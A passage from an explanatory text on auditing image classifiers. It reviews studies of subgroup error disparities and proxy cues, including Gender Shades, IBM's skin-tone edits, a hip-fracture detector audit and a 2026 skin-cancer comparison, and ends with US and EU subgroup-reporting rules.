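Their examples hint that surroundings matter. For soap in a British home, several services listed labels such as "sink", "faucet" or "lavatory", and only IBM's list included a soap dispenser. For soap in a Nepalese home, the labels were mostly foods. But the two photographs show different soap as well as different rooms, so either or both could explain the difference in labels.

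Some errors may come from the labels. Dollar Street sometimes labels an object by its purpose, so a "refrigerator" in a poor household may be a pot that keeps things cool. The annotators who judged the answers all lived in the United States, which could also have affected the scores, although the researchers thought this effect was very small.

*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) uses annotators' descriptions of how some 14,000 Dollar Street images differ from typical ones. For each kind of object, the researchers chose as typical the three images that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. Annotators compared each remaining image with these three, using a list of sixteen factors. The comparisons can show which visible differences tend to accompany errors, but differences that occur together are hard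 to separate, and the choice of typical images depends on one network.

Editing the scene would be more direct and would not require access to the model's weights. An auditor could photograph the same bar of soap in a bathroom and in a kitchen, then submit both photographs to each service. Using real photographs of a movable object would also avoid the damage that cutting and pasting does to an image.

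### Gender classification and skin type

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru audited commercial classifiers that label a face as male or female. In April and May 2017, they tested the classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold as part of their face-analysis services.

The test images were official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers divided the scale into lighter and darker halves. These are the error rates for the resulting groups:

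| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The paper's definition would make these rates the share of wrong answers among faces given a particular label. But the numbers are consistent with each other only if they are the share of each group that the service misclassified, which is how readers usually interpret them. Worst-group accuracy was therefore 79.2% for Microsoft, 65.5% for Face++ and 65.3% for IBM. The test included about 270 darker-skinned women, so each figure has a margin of error of five or six points.

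The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more variation in pose than the European ones, which might have caused part of the disparity. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were more consistent and the parliament included people of many skin types. The three services misclassified 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1% of the darker-skinned women there, and none of the lighter-skinned women. There were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so their true error rate could be as high as 10%, which is still far below the rates for darker-skinned women.

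The table is consistent with several explanations. If Face++ treated dark skin as a sign of "male", its errors on women would rise with darker skin and its errors on men would fall. But its errors on lighter-skinned men were already below 1%, so they could hardly fall further. Microsoft's and IBM's classifiers also made more errors on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. A bias towards "male" can't explain that, so something else must have made at least some of those portraits harder to classify.

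Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rarer in the training data. They do not claim that skin tone itself caused the errors.

### Changing the skin tone in the portraits

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), all at IBM, examined that question on IBM's service in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. They used 1,204 portraits that closely approximated the parliamentary collection. In August 2018 the service correctly classified 82.5% of darker-skinned women, compared with 98.5% of lighter-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru had measured 65.3% for darker-skinned women the year before. IBM had presumably changed the service in the meantime, so an audit of a cloud product can go out of date without any change visible to the customer.

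The researchers found that nearly all the variation in skin type in these portraits was in brightness, not in the other two components of colour. They lightened and darkened the faces either by shifting the brightness by a fixed amount or by adjusting the whole distribution of brightness values to match a chosen skin type. The second method produced more realistic images.

Lightening the skin in the photos corrected the service's answer for 5 of 212 darker-skinned women with the simpler method and 9 with the more realistic one. Darkening it caused new errors for none of the 296 lighter-skinned women with the simpler method and 2 with the more realistic one. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type has a minimal effect and isn't the driver of the disparity.

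The data support a slightly weaker conclusion, that skin tone probably had a small effect and most of the disparity came from something else. Nine women are 4.2% of the group, and the disparity was 16 points, so lightening may have removed about a quarter of it. That share would be smaller if lightening also caused the service to misclassify some women it had previously classified correctly. The average score of darker-skinned women also moved slightly towards "female" with the more realistic method. The 95% confidence interval for this change excluded zero, while the other three intervals included it.

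The edit also has the same problem as the skin-lesion audit. As described, the simpler method adds a constant to the picture's brightness, as a change in exposure would. A small effect is therefore reassuring about both skin tone and exposure, but a large one would not have shown which of them mattered.

Hair length seemed a more likely proxy. The service was right about 75% of darker-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair. Among lighter-skinned women, the figures were 90% and 99.5%. Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women (72%, compared with 46%). If the darker-skinned women had the same mix of hair lengths as the lighter-skinned women, their accuracy would rise from about 80% to 84%:

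$$0.46 \times 75\% + 0.54 \times 92\% \approx 84\%$$

Accuracy for the lighter-skinned women would still be about 95%, so the mix of hair lengths accounts for a little under a third of the disparity. This is a rough estimate, because the accuracies by hair length aren't quite consistent with the overall accuracies in the same paper.

To exclude hair, Muthukumar and colleagues cropped the portraits to the face and trained new classifiers, one of them on features from another IBM service. This classifier correctly classified 66% of darker-skinned women, 80% of lighter-skinned women and over 90% of men. A disparity can therefore arise even when hair is cropped out. But the researchers didn't test the cropped faces on the gender service that customers were using, so the experiment doesn't show that the service ignored hair.

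The researchers also found that a network they had built used lip and eye make-up, a clear example of a proxy, as a strong cue for "female". IBM did not give even these researchers access to its service's internal layers, so they could not inspect those layers to check whether the service used the same cue. They could have tested for it by submitting photographs of the same women with and without make-up.

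### A hip-fracture detector before deployment

An audit can go further when the auditors have the weights, the training data and confirmed diagnoses. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) examined their own hip fracture detector before any clinical use. This appears to be the Australian detector that kept an AUC of 0.99 when Badgeley and colleagues matched patients on other variables.

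On 200 fractures and 200 normal hips from Adelaide, the detector had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. Its AUC was 0.980 on 81 films from Stanford, but the cutoff chosen in Adelaide gave substantially different results there.

AUC measured within a single hospital can't reveal this kind of failure because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the classifier scores every film from a new hospital 0.2 lower because of the hospital's scanner. The films stay in the same order, so the AUC is unchanged, but a fracture that would have scored 0.6 now scores 0.4 and falls below a cutoff of 0.5. A cutoff's performance can also change for other reasons, such as a different mix of patients, so the Stanford result is a reason to investigate the scanner but doesn't prove that it was responsible.

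For the audit, a radiologist defined types of fracture by location and how far the bone had moved, and the researchers compared accuracy across these types and across groups of patients. A radiologist also reviewed every error on the 400 films, using saliency maps. The detector made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease, so doctors can check such films more carefully. This disparity doesn't show that the detector relies on a proxy, because unusual bones could be hard to read even for a detector that uses none.

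The audit provided less evidence about the proxies that had misled other hip-fracture classifiers. The Adelaide records did not include scanner models, so the researchers couldn't group films by scanner. They had also excluded 18,981 of 69,344 hip images because they showed metal implants. This prevented the network from using an implant as a cue for fracture, but it means a hospital would have to keep such films away from the detector or test it on them separately.

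### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of examination into a general procedure, with the hip-fracture detector as its example. It adapts an existing framework with five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

In scoping, the auditor establishes what the classifier is for and what harm it could do. For the invented hospital, the auditor would establish whether the classifier is for the emergency department or for searching old films, which determines whether a drain counts as legitimate evidence. In mapping, the next stage, the auditor lists the parts of the system and its surroundings that could contribute to an error, such as the scanner, the patients and the staff who read the result. The auditor then gathers the relevant documents, tests the classifier and decides how to reduce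 the risks.

During the audit, the auditor carries out a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing how each part of a system could fail and what would happen as a result. Liu and colleagues say the analysis is mainly useful for guiding the auditor's thinking, and that it can't establish whether a system is acceptable or identify every risk in advance. They want makers and users to share responsibility for auditing. Makers can retrain the classifier, but a hospital can usually change only when and how its staff use it.

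Their unusually broad definition of an error includes correct answers that the classifier clearly reached in a flawed way, because such answers suggest future errors. In the invented hospital, some of the classifier's 152 correct detections of drained collapses might be errors in this sense, although they would count as successes in every accuracy figure.

Liu and colleagues recommend three tests. Two of them, reviewing errors and comparing subgroups, would usually miss correct answers that rely on a proxy such as a drain. Error review covers only wrong answers, and a subgroup comparison reveals the problem only if someone has recorded which films show drains. The third test, adversarial testing, could find these cases if the auditor alters inputs, for instance by removing drains from correctly classified films. An auditor who follows the procedure should therefore include some correct answers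 among the cases for closer study.

### A 2026 comparison on clinical skin cases

Recent evaluations still focus on accuracy, even when they aim for realistic conditions. In *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (*JAMA Dermatology*, June 2026), Julien Anriot and colleagues compared three AI models with 652 physicians. The models were an older neural network and two versions of PanDerm, a newer model for skin images. The abstract describes them as algorithms under evaluation and doesn't mention use in clinics.

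The 1,117 cases represented everyday clinical scenarios, according to the abstract. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, adds that the cases were standardised and that the researchers deliberately included rare and atypical tumours. The overall accuracy therefore doesn't estimate accuracy on a clinic's ordinary mix of patients.

Physicians with more than ten years of experience diagnosed 74.2% of cases correctly. The image-only version of PanDerm reached 72.2%, the version that also used clinical photographs and patient information 66.3%, and the older network 56.7%. On the simpler choice between benign and malignant, the image-only version recognised 94% of benign lesions and its accuracy averaged 82% over the two labels, so it must have recognised only about 70% of malignant lesions.

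The study measured only accuracy, so it did not test reliance on proxies, but some of its results could be starting points for such a test. Anriot and colleagues suggest that PanDerm did worse with extra information because its training photographs were close-ups, while the clinical photographs in the test showed the lesion from farther away. An auditor could check this by cropping those photographs around the lesion and running the model again. If accuracy recovered, the wider view was part of the problem, and the auditor could then alter the surrounding skin in the original images to find out which of its properties mattered.

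The researchers also noticed that many of the cancers both versions missed seemed to be on the hands or feet, and suggested that public training data contain too few such cases. This explanation is again plausible but untested. The study had too few examples of darker skin to settle the question that DeGrave and colleagues had left open.

### Subgroup reporting in US and EU rules

Regulators' requirements also focus more on differences between groups of people than on the reasons for them. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on premarket approval, as quoted by Liu and colleagues, makers should describe the patients for whom a device is intended, and "any differences related to gender, race/ethnicity, etc should be included in the labeling". Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include, where appropriate, its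 performance for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used.

Neither provision requires evidence that the classifier's output stays the same when a proxy changes. The maker of the hypothetical hospital's classifier could report its sensitivity by sex, age and ethnicity without separating films that show a drain from those that don't.

DeGrave and colleagues recommend that regulators also examine performance across cameras, regions, lighting conditions and skin tones. The reported groups would then include some likely proxies, but only those that someone has thought to list and record. A regulator could also ask for paired tests such as the colour shift. The maker could run these on its own images and report how many answers changed, without disclosing the weights or any patient's photograph.
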